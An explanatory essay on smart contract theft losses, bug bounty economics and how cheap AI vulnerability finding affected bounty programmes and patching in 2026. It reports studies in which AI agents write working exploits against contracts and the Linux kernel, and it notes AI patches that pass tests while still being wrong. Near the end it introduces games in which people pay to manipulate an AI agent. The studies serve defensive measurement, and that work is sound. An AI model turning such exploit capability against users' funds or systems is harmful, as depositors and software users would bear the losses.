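A flaw in a smart contract is much easier to value than a phone exploit, whose worth depends on who buys it and whom they want to spy on. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and it can hold money and pay it out without anyone's approval. People use these programs to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency, which is known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. If a flaw lets a stranger withdraw every deposit, an exploit is worth roughly the sum of the deposits.

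For this reason, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, chose smart contracts to measure the hacking skill of AI systems. The code is often public, anyone can see how much money a contract holds, and an attacker can rehearse a theft on a private copy of the blockchain. The real theft may take seconds, and no bank can reverse it. Because the balance is visible, owners can set a bounty as a share of the money at risk instead of guessing what a broker might pay for the flaw.

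### Losses from contract flaws and from stolen keys

Thieves take most stolen cryptocurrency without exploiting a contract flaw. A thief who steals a key, the secret number that authorises payments, can empty an account even if the code has no flaws. Bounties for contract flaws don't cover such thefts.

The security firm Hacken put all losses in 2025 at $4.0 billion. Failures of access control, which include stolen keys, accounted for $2.1 billion, and phishing for another $950 million. Contract flaws therefore caused at most 23% of the total, and Hacken put their share at about 10% for the first three quarters. Hacken's quarterly totals for the first half of 2026 add up to $1.25 billion. Contract flaws accounted for 14% of that, with $86.2 million in the first quarter (a Hacken figure relayed by MEXC) and $87.7 million in the second. They caused 72 of the 111 incidents but only a small share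 of the losses, because a typical contract theft is much smaller than a typical key theft.

The same figures imply that contract flaws cost about $290 million in the first half of 2025, so losses fell by 40% in a year. The whole fall is due to one theft of $223 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025. Excluding that theft, losses rose from about $68 million to $174 million.

Frances's *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* reports losses from all causes of $8.74 billion in 2026 up to 31 October. The exchange Binance lost $6.36 billion of that in one night. Without Binance, the total was $2.38 billion, slightly less than in the same months of 2025, although incidents rose from 120 to 325. The security firm PeckShield counted another $269 million in November, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November*. Trackers disagree widely about what to include.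 For the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 344 incidents, about three times as many as Hacken, so only comparisons within one tracker mean much.

Bounty payments are small next to these losses. Immunefi, the largest bounty platform for smart contracts, opened in December 2020 and had paid researchers about $100 million by mid-2024, less than thieves took from smart contracts in the first half of 2026. Bounties could still be good value for money, since one payment may have prevented a theft many times its size.

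### One flaw reported, one used

In April 2022 a researcher known as pwning.eth found a flaw in Aurora, a system that runs Ethereum programs on another blockchain. A user could withdraw ether, Ethereum's currency, from Aurora and still keep the same amount there. A thief could have done this repeatedly to take more than 70,000 ether, then worth about $200 million. The researcher reported the flaw through Immunefi, and Aurora fixed it before anyone used it. The reward was $6 million, or 3% of the money at risk.

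In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding mistake in the contracts of Balancer, a trading application. Rounding 8,000,000.9 down to 8,000,000 makes almost no difference, but rounding 8.9 down to 8 loses about a tenth of the amount. The attacker made some of the recorded balances tiny, then traded repeatedly, gaining a little from each error. According to Мінфін's *На 969% більше* (2025), PeckShield put the losses of Balancer and its forks (copies of its code run by other teams) at $137.4 million, of which $39 million was recovered. Balancer offered the attacker up to 20% of the money for returning the rest, but the attacker did not accept.

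### When a finder reports

A finder who cares only about money will compare the bounty with what a theft would bring. Let V be the sum a thief could take, and k the share the thief expects to keep after freezes, failed transfers and laundering costs. Let L be the legal risk in money, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the finder thinks the punishment would be. The finder reports when the bounty B satisfies

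B > kV − L.

If the bounty B is 10% of the funds at risk, V, the finder reports when L > (k − 0.1)V. If a thief can expect to keep half the money (k = 0.5), the legal risk L must be worth more than 40% of the funds for the finder to report.

Suppose the chance of punishment is 5%. For a flaw worth $100,000, the bounty is $10,000 and theft would bring the finder $40,000 more, so the legal risk outweighs the extra money only if the finder considers punishment worse than losing $800,000. Many people would consider prison that bad. For a flaw worth $100 million, punishment would have to seem worse than losing $800 million. A bounty with a fixed percentage is thus weakest where the most money is at stake. However, a $10 million reward already makes the finder rich, and another $40 million may not seem worth years of hiding.

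Researchers have not measured k well. About 7% of the money stolen in 2025 was returned and about half remained unspent, according to Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026). The unspent money may be hard to launder, or the thieves may be waiting. Recovery depends on the kind of theft. The security firm Blockaid found that teams could sometimes freeze money taken through code flaws or negotiate its return, while money taken with stolen keys usually vanished, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. Balancer and its forks recovered 28% of their stolen money. If the thief could keep the other 72%, a 10% bounty would have been more attractive than theft only if avoiding the legal risk was worth about $85 million to the thief.

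Some attackers face almost no legal risk. Hacken attributes nearly 52% of the losses in 2025 to North Korea, whose hackers work for a government that will not prosecute them. Many researchers, by contrast, would never steal, so a bounty only has to pay them for the time they spend searching.

Projects also have trouble paying 10%. The deposits belong to users, so a young project may guard $200 million without having $20 million of its own. Users also lose the most from a theft, which gives the project a reason to offer too little.

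### What AI agents can steal, and at what cost

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that lets a general language model attack contracts. The model reads a contract's code, writes an exploit and runs it on a copy of the blockchain. If the exploit fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, up to a total of five attempts. An attempt counts only if it ends with more money than it started with, so nobody has to check whether the flaw is real. Gervais and Zhou tried six models on 36 past thefts, 26 of which were reproduced by at least one model. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59.

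They then asked when such scanning pays. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw the tool can find, and each scan costs $3. An attacker and a bounty hunter use the same tool, so each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. The attacker takes the full value V, while the hunter receives 10% of it. Their expected profits per scan are

attacker: 0.001 × V/2 − 3

bounty hunter: 0.001 × 0.1V/2 − 3.

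An attacker breaks even when a flaw lets them steal $6,000, while a bounty hunter breaks even when the same flaw puts $60,000 at risk. Finding one flaw takes about 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty. Cheaper scans lower both break-even values but leave the ratio unchanged. A 50% bounty would reduce the gap to twofold. Gervais and Zhou also ignore the cost of laundering. If a thief keeps only half the money, the attacker's break-even value rises to $12,000 and the gap falls to fivefold.

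They ask whether AI agents will inevitably favour attack, but their defender is an outsider working for bounties. An owner who scans a contract before launch protects all of V, races no one and scans only that contract. If the scan finds a flaw 54% of the time and a thief would otherwise certainly use it, the scan pays for itself once V exceeds about $5,600, slightly below the attacker's threshold. Their model shows that outside hunters on a 10% bounty will leave small contracts unsearched. The owner still has to care about depositors' money and scan again when better models appear.

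Starting early matters too. Gervais and Zhou traced how long 19 past flaws had been open before each theft, and simulated whether A1 would have found them in time. Their abstract gives a success rate of 86–89% for an immediate start and 6–21% after a week's delay, but the first range counts only whether the run would have finished in time, not how often it finds the flaw. When both are counted, o3-pro's chance of success falls from 46.5% with an immediate start to 21% after a week's delay.

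Xiao and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent once, in simulation, on each of 2,849 recent contracts that had no known thefts and at least $1,000 available for trading. It found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, at a cost of $3,476. An attacker would have made $218, while a bounty hunter paid 10% of the flaws' value would have received $369 and lost more than $3,100. The discovery rate of about one in 1,400 suggests that Gervais and Zhou's assumption of one in 1,000 was reasonable.

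Neither flaw stayed secret for long. The researchers got no reply from one developer, and an anonymous stranger rescued that contract's money before they could arrange a rescue themselves. They found no way to contact the other developer, and four days after the agent's discovery, a thief who had found the same flaw independently took about $1,000. Two cases are too few to establish a rediscovery rate, but flaws that cost under $2,000 each to find are presumably much easier to rediscover than the secret exploits in the RAND study. A bounty could not have helped either contract without a developer to receive the report.

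### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Most other tests use contracts that people have already robbed or that auditors have found to be flawed. Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 past thefts, and ten models together reproduced 207 of them. The models might have read about these thefts in training, so 34 later thefts are a better test. Three models reproduced 19 of those, worth $4.6 million, but two thefts made up 92% of that value.

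EVMbench, which OpenAI and two blockchain firms released in February 2026, draws on 120 flaws from audit contests. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agents tested found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Most of the contests took place before the models were released. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, found that at least four supposedly severe flaws in the data could not be exploited in practice.

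Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but five agents failed to turn any of the 22 into a profitable attack. Two months later, however, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited the flaws behind all 12 thefts, worth $35 million, in an updated SCONE-bench. The newer model probably explains part of the difference, but the test rules also differed. Cheng and colleagues allowed eight tries, and the original SCONE-bench started agents with a million units of the blockchain's currency, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to prepare the tokens for an attack themselves.

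*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested repair. The best agents scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws but only 23.4% on patching them.

| Study | Contracts tested | Best result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 past thefts | 26 reproduced by at least one model | $3.59 per run for the best model |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 with no known flaw | 2 new flaws, worth $3,694 | $3,476 in total |
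| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts after the models' release | 65% of flaws identified, none exploited | Not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 thefts after the models' training | All exploited, worth $35 million | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 past thefts | $57.4 million taken in simulation | $2.39 per case |

Comparing the last row's $57.4 million with its total cost of about $480 would greatly exaggerate the profit from real attacks. Every contract in that test had a flaw, while a real attacker would pay to scan many sound contracts for each flawed one. Xiao and colleagues' search of live contracts is better evidence about profit, although it used models from 2025.

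### Survival and repair

People often treat a contract that has held money for years as safe, which is reasonable up to a point because thousands of attackers could have robbed it. But the contract may be no more secure than when it was launched. Suppose that half of 1,000 contracts have a flaw, that each flawed contract has a 50% chance of being emptied in any year, and that nobody repairs anything. After three years, about 62 flawed contracts and 500 sound ones remain. The share with a flaw has fallen from 50% to 11% only because the other flawed contracts were emptied.

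This calculation assumes that attackers don't get better. A flaw that no human would have noticed can survive for years, then become easy to find when AI makes reading code less work. Balancer's vulnerable design had been in use for years before the theft. Blockaid counted about five attacks on old contracts in May and June 2026. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) links a rise in attacks on small and old contracts to AI, though it allows that people may just be noticing more of them.

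There is also some evidence that security has improved. Protos quotes Mitchell Amador of Immunefi as saying that the security of these protocols "has improved dramatically", with total and average losses well below their 2022 peaks. His company sells bounty services, but ForkLog reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis also found low DeFi losses in 2025, even though deposits rose. Neither finding shows that flaws were repaired, because losses per dollar would also fall if depositors moved their money to contracts that had survived, or if thieves turned to stealing keys. Expert audits don't guarantee safety either. Hacken counted six audited protocols that attackers exploited in the first quarter of 2026, one of which had been through 18 audits.

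Repair is difficult because the basic design of a blockchain prevents anyone from changing a program once it is in place. Developers have several ways around this. One is to put a small contract in front that forwards every request to a second contract, and later redirect the requests to a repaired version. But anyone who holds or steals the key that controls the forwarding can send those requests to a malicious version instead. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* traces 88.3% of that quarter's losses to compromised keys and signing systems.

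An owner who can only pause a contract has less control than one who can change it, but many of Balancer's older pools could be paused only for a limited time after launch, and that time had passed. If a contract can be neither changed nor paused, its developers can only ask users to withdraw, or use the flaw themselves to move the money to safety before a thief takes it. Thieves can learn where to look from a public warning, which also leaves forks exposed until their own teams act. A bug may also stay open after it is known. According to Blockaid, attackers exploited the Verus bridge twice in about two months through the same contract and the same class of bug.

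Limiting the damage may work better. According to Catenaa, Chainalysis credits quick detection and a collective decision by Venus Protocol's governing body with preventing permanent losses in a September 2025 incident. But somebody must have the power to intervene, which raises the problem of keys again.

### Obscure code in zero-knowledge systems

Some blockchain programs, such as those that check zero-knowledge proofs, are much harder to read than an ordinary smart contract. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, it can show that a payment is valid without showing who made it. Programmers write the statement as a circuit, a set of equations that a valid proof must satisfy. If one equation is missing, a thief may be able to prove something false, such as owning somebody else's money.

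For years thieves left these systems alone because few attackers understood the code and simpler contracts often held more money. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* calls this an "accidental shelter". If obscurity had protected the code, we would expect the first successful attacks to require rare mathematical skill.

The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits came in 2026. In one, friendly hackers rescued about $1.5 million, and in the other someone took 5 ether. Both projects used a well-established proof system that requires a one-off setup with secret random numbers, and neither had completed the setup correctly. zkSecurity says that auditors usually treat this step as out of scope, and that a very simple prompt to an AI model finds the error immediately. The long absence of attacks therefore showed only that few people had looked, and an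 unclaimed prize can mean the same.

More costly thefts followed. In June 2026 thieves drained Aztec Connect, a retired system that still held money, twice within a few days, taking about $2.2 million each time. The first thief got past a check in an ordinary contract, and the second exploited an equation missing from a circuit. In May THORChain, which relies on a different kind of advanced cryptography, had lost $10.8 million through a flaw in its signature scheme that was already public.

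These cases are good evidence against relying on obscurity, but weaker evidence that AI caused the thefts. zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing service, does not show that the attackers used AI, and competent people could have found the unfinished setups without AI. zkSecurity's own AI tools found real flaws in cryptographic code from Cloudflare and others, but missed some that its staff found later.

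## What cheap AI bug finding did to bounties in 2026

Finding flaws used to be slow work for skilled specialists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could do much of this work by itself, in both ordinary software and smart contracts. Bounty hunters were already using earlier models to write their reports. During the year several bounty programmes closed, and software maintainers struggled to keep up with checking reports and fixing flaws.

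### What it costs to find a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search procedure. The researchers put a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then searched different files and ran the program to test suspected flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

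A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is a fairer measure of the price. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and revealed a 16-year-old flaw that years of heavy automated testing had missed.

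If the OpenBSD runs, which cost at most $20,000 in total, produced 40 findings, each cost at most $500. At the average of $2,775 that Mozilla paid between 2017 and 2019, 40 bounties would have cost $111,000. This comparison favours the model, because the $20,000 excludes the cost of having people check the findings, and many of the flaws may have been too minor to earn a bounty.

Exploits became cheaper too. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The two exploits they describe cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several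 hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the test, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

Anthropic sells these models, and outsiders cannot check most of its findings until the flaws are fixed. But other companies had similar results. Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations early access to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft said its patch counts would keep growing for some time.

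### Programmes that closed

The first well-known bounty to close was curl's, which ended at the end of January 2026, before Mythos Preview. curl is a free program for transferring data, and over 30 billion devices use it, according to SecurityWeek. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the reward for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Still, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

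The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in shared open-source software, followed in March, and the database company Turso in May. On 1 October Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its bounty for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's reason was a large rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and suggested that researchers try its other programmes in the meantime. One of these pays for security improvements to Google's open-source code, and such payments may now be more useful than rewards for finding flaws.

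Rewards attract invalid reports when a report costs almost nothing to write. Suppose an AI tool writes reports for $1 each and a valid one earns $1,000. A hunter profits if more than one report in 1,000 is valid. At about that rate, if the owner's staff need half an hour to reject each bad report, they spend about 500 hours for every valid one. The hunter has no reason to check the reports first, because the owner's staff will do it.

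### Invalid reports and valid ones

If the reward caused the flood of reports at curl, ending it should have helped, and in one sense it did. Stenberg (2026) explained in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had stopped by April, but reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. The curl team confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports became common. Many of the others described real bugs that were not security flaws. In one April week, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 11 April 2026.

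Removing the reward may have driven away people who cared only about money. AI tools also improved during those months, so the closure may explain only part of the change. Google was still paying for reports in October and most of those it received were invalid, which supports the first explanation. But Google and curl differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

Good reports can take more work than bad ones, because somebody must reproduce the flaw, fix it, test the fix and warn users. By late May the curl team was receiving more than one report a day. Willison (2026) relays in *The pressure* that Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and that his wife had become concerned. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

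In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He later put the number confirmed so far that year at 81 (Stenberg, 2026). However, the flaws tend not to be severe. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that every curl vulnerability of the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the most recent high-severity one was from October 2023.

SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, and quotes the security company Aisle as saying that curl's easy bugs are long gone. But other people and tools found dozens of vulnerabilities in curl the same year. If Mythos Preview had been the only searcher, curl would have looked almost free of flaws. A strong searcher's failure to find more bugs is better evidence of security than an unclaimed prize, but it can still be badly misleading.

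Stenberg announced that, as of 26 October, curl asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and keeps only more serious reports private. Almost all recent flaws fall into the lower categories, so most will now be public before anyone fixes them. Secrecy protects users less when anyone with the same AI tool can find the same flaw, and private reports take extra work to handle. However, the policy depends on people judging severity correctly before they post.

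Curl has also joined a service through which Anthropic scans important open-source code, and it received its first message on 5 November, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. This gives the project another source of reports without a bounty, although its staff still have to deal with whatever the scans find.

### The race for severe flaws

Bounty platforms have responded to the flood of reports with rules that make reporting harder. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, began permanently banning people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first reward. Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. In the example of the $1 report, a $10 deposit would raise the share of valid reports a hunter needs to profit from one in 1,000 to about one in 92.

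The same anti-spam rules can discourage capable researchers. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but the staff who handled the reports closed the reports without a reward because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required an actual attack. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) cite this case as an example in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, then ask when a company gains from such rules.

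They start from a model that Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang published in 2024. A company releases a program and commits to a reward for severe flaws. Expert hunters, who report flaws, and criminal attackers, who exploit them, then decide how hard to search for the same flaws. Only the first finder gains, because the company repairs a flaw after a report or an attack. The full model also includes less skilled hunters, who look only for minor flaws.

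Suppose there are n experts who each put in effort α, and m attackers who each put in effort μ. Let s be the total number of searchers, n + m. The chance that a particular expert reaches a flaw first is

(s − 1)α/(s[(n − 1)α + mμ]).

The square brackets contain the effort of that expert's rivals. If everyone works equally hard, each searcher's chance is 1/s. If the attackers work harder, each expert's chance falls. The formula for an attacker is the same with the roles reversed.

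Each expert chooses the effort that maximises

K × (chance of being first) × (p + r) − ½cα²,

where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release, p is the bounty, r is what a successful report is worth to the expert's reputation, and c sets the cost of effort. Because effort is squared, doubling it costs four times as much. An attacker faces the same kind of choice, with the profit from an exploit in place of p + r.

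Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang showed that a higher bounty for severe flaws makes the experts more likely to win the race and the attackers less likely, and that a company with well-chosen bounties earns more than one with no programme. In their model, hackers have already chosen sides, whereas in Zhou and Hui's model they report a flaw or use it depending on which pays more. The 2024 model assumes that reading reports costs the company nothing, so the number of reports affects neither the bounty nor the attack.

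### Rules that attackers never face

Oyama and colleagues add two costs. Experts bear a participation cost, which stands for deposits, identity checks and the time needed to prove that a flaw is exploitable. The company pays for triage in proportion to the experts' total effort. Attackers bear neither cost because they do not use the platform.

Experts keep joining until the expected gain from searching only just covers the participation cost. In the main numerical example there are ten attackers, a successful attack costs the company 30, and the bounty stays at 20.46. Oyama and colleagues raise the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.175, with these results (the last four rows follow from their published figures):

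| | Before the new rules | After the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Experts' total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that an attacker reaches a remaining severe flaw first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected damage | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The remaining experts work harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60%. Expected damage rises by about 3.6, while bounty payments fall by about 2.4. If triage is free, the company is about 1.2 worse off.

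Whether the rules help the company depends on β, the cost of triage per unit of expert effort. Without triage costs, the rules lose the company 1.18. But they also reduce total effort by 5.57 units, which saves 5.57β in triage, so the company gains overall when β is above about 0.211. The rules leave it about 0.62 worse off when β is 0.1 and about 1.05 better off when β is 0.4.

The threshold is higher for companies with more to lose, rising from 0.118 when an attack costs 10 to 0.849 when it costs 100. At 100, however, the fixed bounty is too low to keep any experts after the rules change, so the company has effectively lost its programme. The platform may not notice the damage. In the main example, each remaining expert's chance of being first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the experts appear more successful even as attackers win more races.

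In the main example, the new rules don't benefit a company that can reset its bounty, whatever its triage cost, because it can reduce the number of reports by offering less money. At a triage cost of 0.2, its best response to the rules is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. This keeps 6.3 of the 15.0 experts, all of whom would have left at the old bounty. The company's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

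This argument fails if many people would search without being paid. The company cannot set the bounty below zero, so it cannot use the bounty to reduce the number of reports. Oyama and colleagues find that strict rules can then help even a company that resets its bounty, if triage is expensive enough. They treat this case as an exception, but it resembles what happened to curl in 2026, when it stopped paying and received more reports than before.

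The exact threshold should not guide policy. Oyama and colleagues chose the numbers for comparison with the earlier model, and attackers win most races even before the rules change. When they set the attackers' share of wins between 5% and 50%, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. They also assume every report costs the same to check. Most importantly, the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the benefit platforms wanted from their rules and mainly shows the harm from losing capable researchers.

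The race also matters only if hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. The evidence from browsers and RAND's exploits gave some reason to doubt that they do. AI tools may make this overlap more likely, because people who use the same models should find many of the same flaws. Stenberg reported that curl now often receives detailed duplicate reports.

A company can still use its own records for a cautious check, which assumes that attackers exploit every severe flaw that hunters stop reporting. The extra damage is then the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of an attack. If the rules save more than that, they have certainly helped. Suppose a company saves $200,000 a year on triage and bounties but receives three fewer valid severe reports. If an attack costs $50,000, the extra damage is at most $150,000, so the rules were worthwhile. If an attack costs $1 million, the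 damage could be as high as $3 million, and the check is inconclusive.

### The queue for repairs

Screening out bad reports doesn't help a maintainer who has too many good ones. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 5,087 in 680 projects.

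| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate of patching, developers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check may be wrong.

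One reason Anthropic gave in May for the low number of patches was that most developers were still within the 90 days they customarily get before a finder publishes a flaw. That explains much less now, because the 90 days had ended by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, 967 of the 1,596, or 61%, would still have had no known patch in November.

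Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but developers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then. The average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical wait may be much longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

Anthropic also has a backlog of reports. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those to be real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws. It says limited capacity is holding back the rest.

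Anthropic's 94% is not comparable with curl's 15–16%. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach them in normal use, while curl counts only reports that its own team accepts as vulnerabilities. A security firm can therefore confirm a finding that the maintainer, after spending time on it, classes as "just a bug".

In June, Schneier found it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each of 7,349 findings, so others can later check whether the company has changed its account of them. A fingerprint cannot show that an unpublished finding is real. The details Anthropic has published, with identifiers for flaws in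 well-known programs, are stronger evidence but cover a small share of the total.

Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers can use similar tools, though these cases don't show that attackers had found the flaws too.

Majumdar and Chavan's convergence theorems assume that the owner repairs every known flaw before the next round of testing. In 2026 many maintainers could not do this. If a team can repair five flaws a week and scanners find ten, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows by 260 a year, and cheaper scanning would make it grow faster.

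### Patches written by AI

AI models can also write patches, which might let repair catch up with discovery. The best recent evidence comes from tests of AI-written patches by Team Atlanta, a group of university and company researchers. The team had already won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated bug finding and repair run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, summarised the tests.

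Team Atlanta tried ten combinations of model and coding tool on 63 crashes from the contest and examined all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 71% of the flaws, up from about 52% a year earlier. But about 20% of the patches from even the best combinations passed every automated check and were still wrong. Some changed how the program normally behaved. Others treated only the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory to stop an overflow without fixing the miscalculation that caused it. The summary appears to be partly AI-written and gives slightly different success rates in another passage, so these figures are approximate.

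If 71 of every 100 patches are correct and another 20 are wrong but pass the tests, 91 patches pass and about 22% of those are wrong. Someone who understands the program has to read all 91 to find the bad 20. Automatic patching saves some of the maintainer's time, but it also creates more code to check.

A wrong patch that passes its tests can be worse than an obvious failure. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a failed repair only delays convergence, but a maintainer who believes a flaw is fixed may stop looking for it. If the project publishes the patch, attackers also learn where to look.

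Organisations that repair their own code have patched flaws faster than volunteers. Anthropic says that customers of its scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a model less capable than Mythos Preview. These customers could test and release a repair without first reporting the flaw to someone else. The figure comes from the seller and does not show how severe the flaws were, but it is still far larger than the 97 patches for the open-source reports.

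### Searching first or repairing late

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, though they think attackers could do better at first. Their precedent is fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. When fuzzing became common, people worried that it would help attackers, and attackers did use it, but developers of major open-source projects now routinely use it to find flaws themselves.

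Developers have a large advantage because they can scan new code before anyone else sees it. A flaw found then never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch. A reader commenting on Stenberg's April post quoted Mozilla's argument that a program's defects are finite and that people can now hope to find them all. A commenter from HAProxy, a program that directs internet traffic, likewise expected fewer reports once developers had worked through a backlog of old bugs.

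The number of flaws depends on new code as well as old. Stenberg pointed out that curl's developers keep adding flaws when they fix bugs and build features. In the earlier example, a product settled near 1,000 open flaws because updates added ten per round and testers had a 1% chance of finding each one. If AI raises that chance to 50%, the average falls to about 20, provided developers can repair ten flaws per round. Better searching can therefore bring a large, lasting reduction in open flaws without eliminating them.

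Stenberg was more worried about the near future. Attackers can use the same tools as defenders, and can start before projects have the time or people to fix the flaws. Users must then install the new versions, which may take even longer. Until they do, each patch can help attackers. For their Linux exploits, Carlini and colleagues gave the model only flaws that developers had already fixed. In less than a day each, the model turned the two flaws they describe into attacks on an unpatched computer.

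The two views mostly concern different software. Firefox's developers can repair hundreds of flaws and send the new version to users automatically. A volunteer may take months to repair a library, and manufacturers may have built the old version into devices that nobody updates. Staying above the deterrence threshold requires faster repair as well as faster searching, and AI has so far sped up searching much more than repair.

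Some developers can remove a whole class of flaws with one repair. Stenberg judged that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents programs from reading or writing the wrong part of memory, would probably have avoided 14 of curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, leaving the other 83%.

Other defences protect users before flaws are fixed. Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of them into a successful remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of protection. Carlini and colleagues expect layers that merely make attacks tedious to become less useful, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They have more confidence in hard barriers, such as rules that prevent a computer from running data as code.

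## Games in which attackers pay to try

Cantina's deposit makes people pay for bad reports. Some blockchain games charge attackers for every attempt to manipulate an AI agent and add part of each fee to the prize. Sui Sentinel's *AI Agent Security Through Economic Incentives* (2025) claims that in its game "the best security practices emerge through economic competition rather than theoretical analysis". The idea has some appeal because these games record every failed attempt, whereas a company with an unclaimed bounty cannot tell how many people have searched for flaws.

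### Freysa

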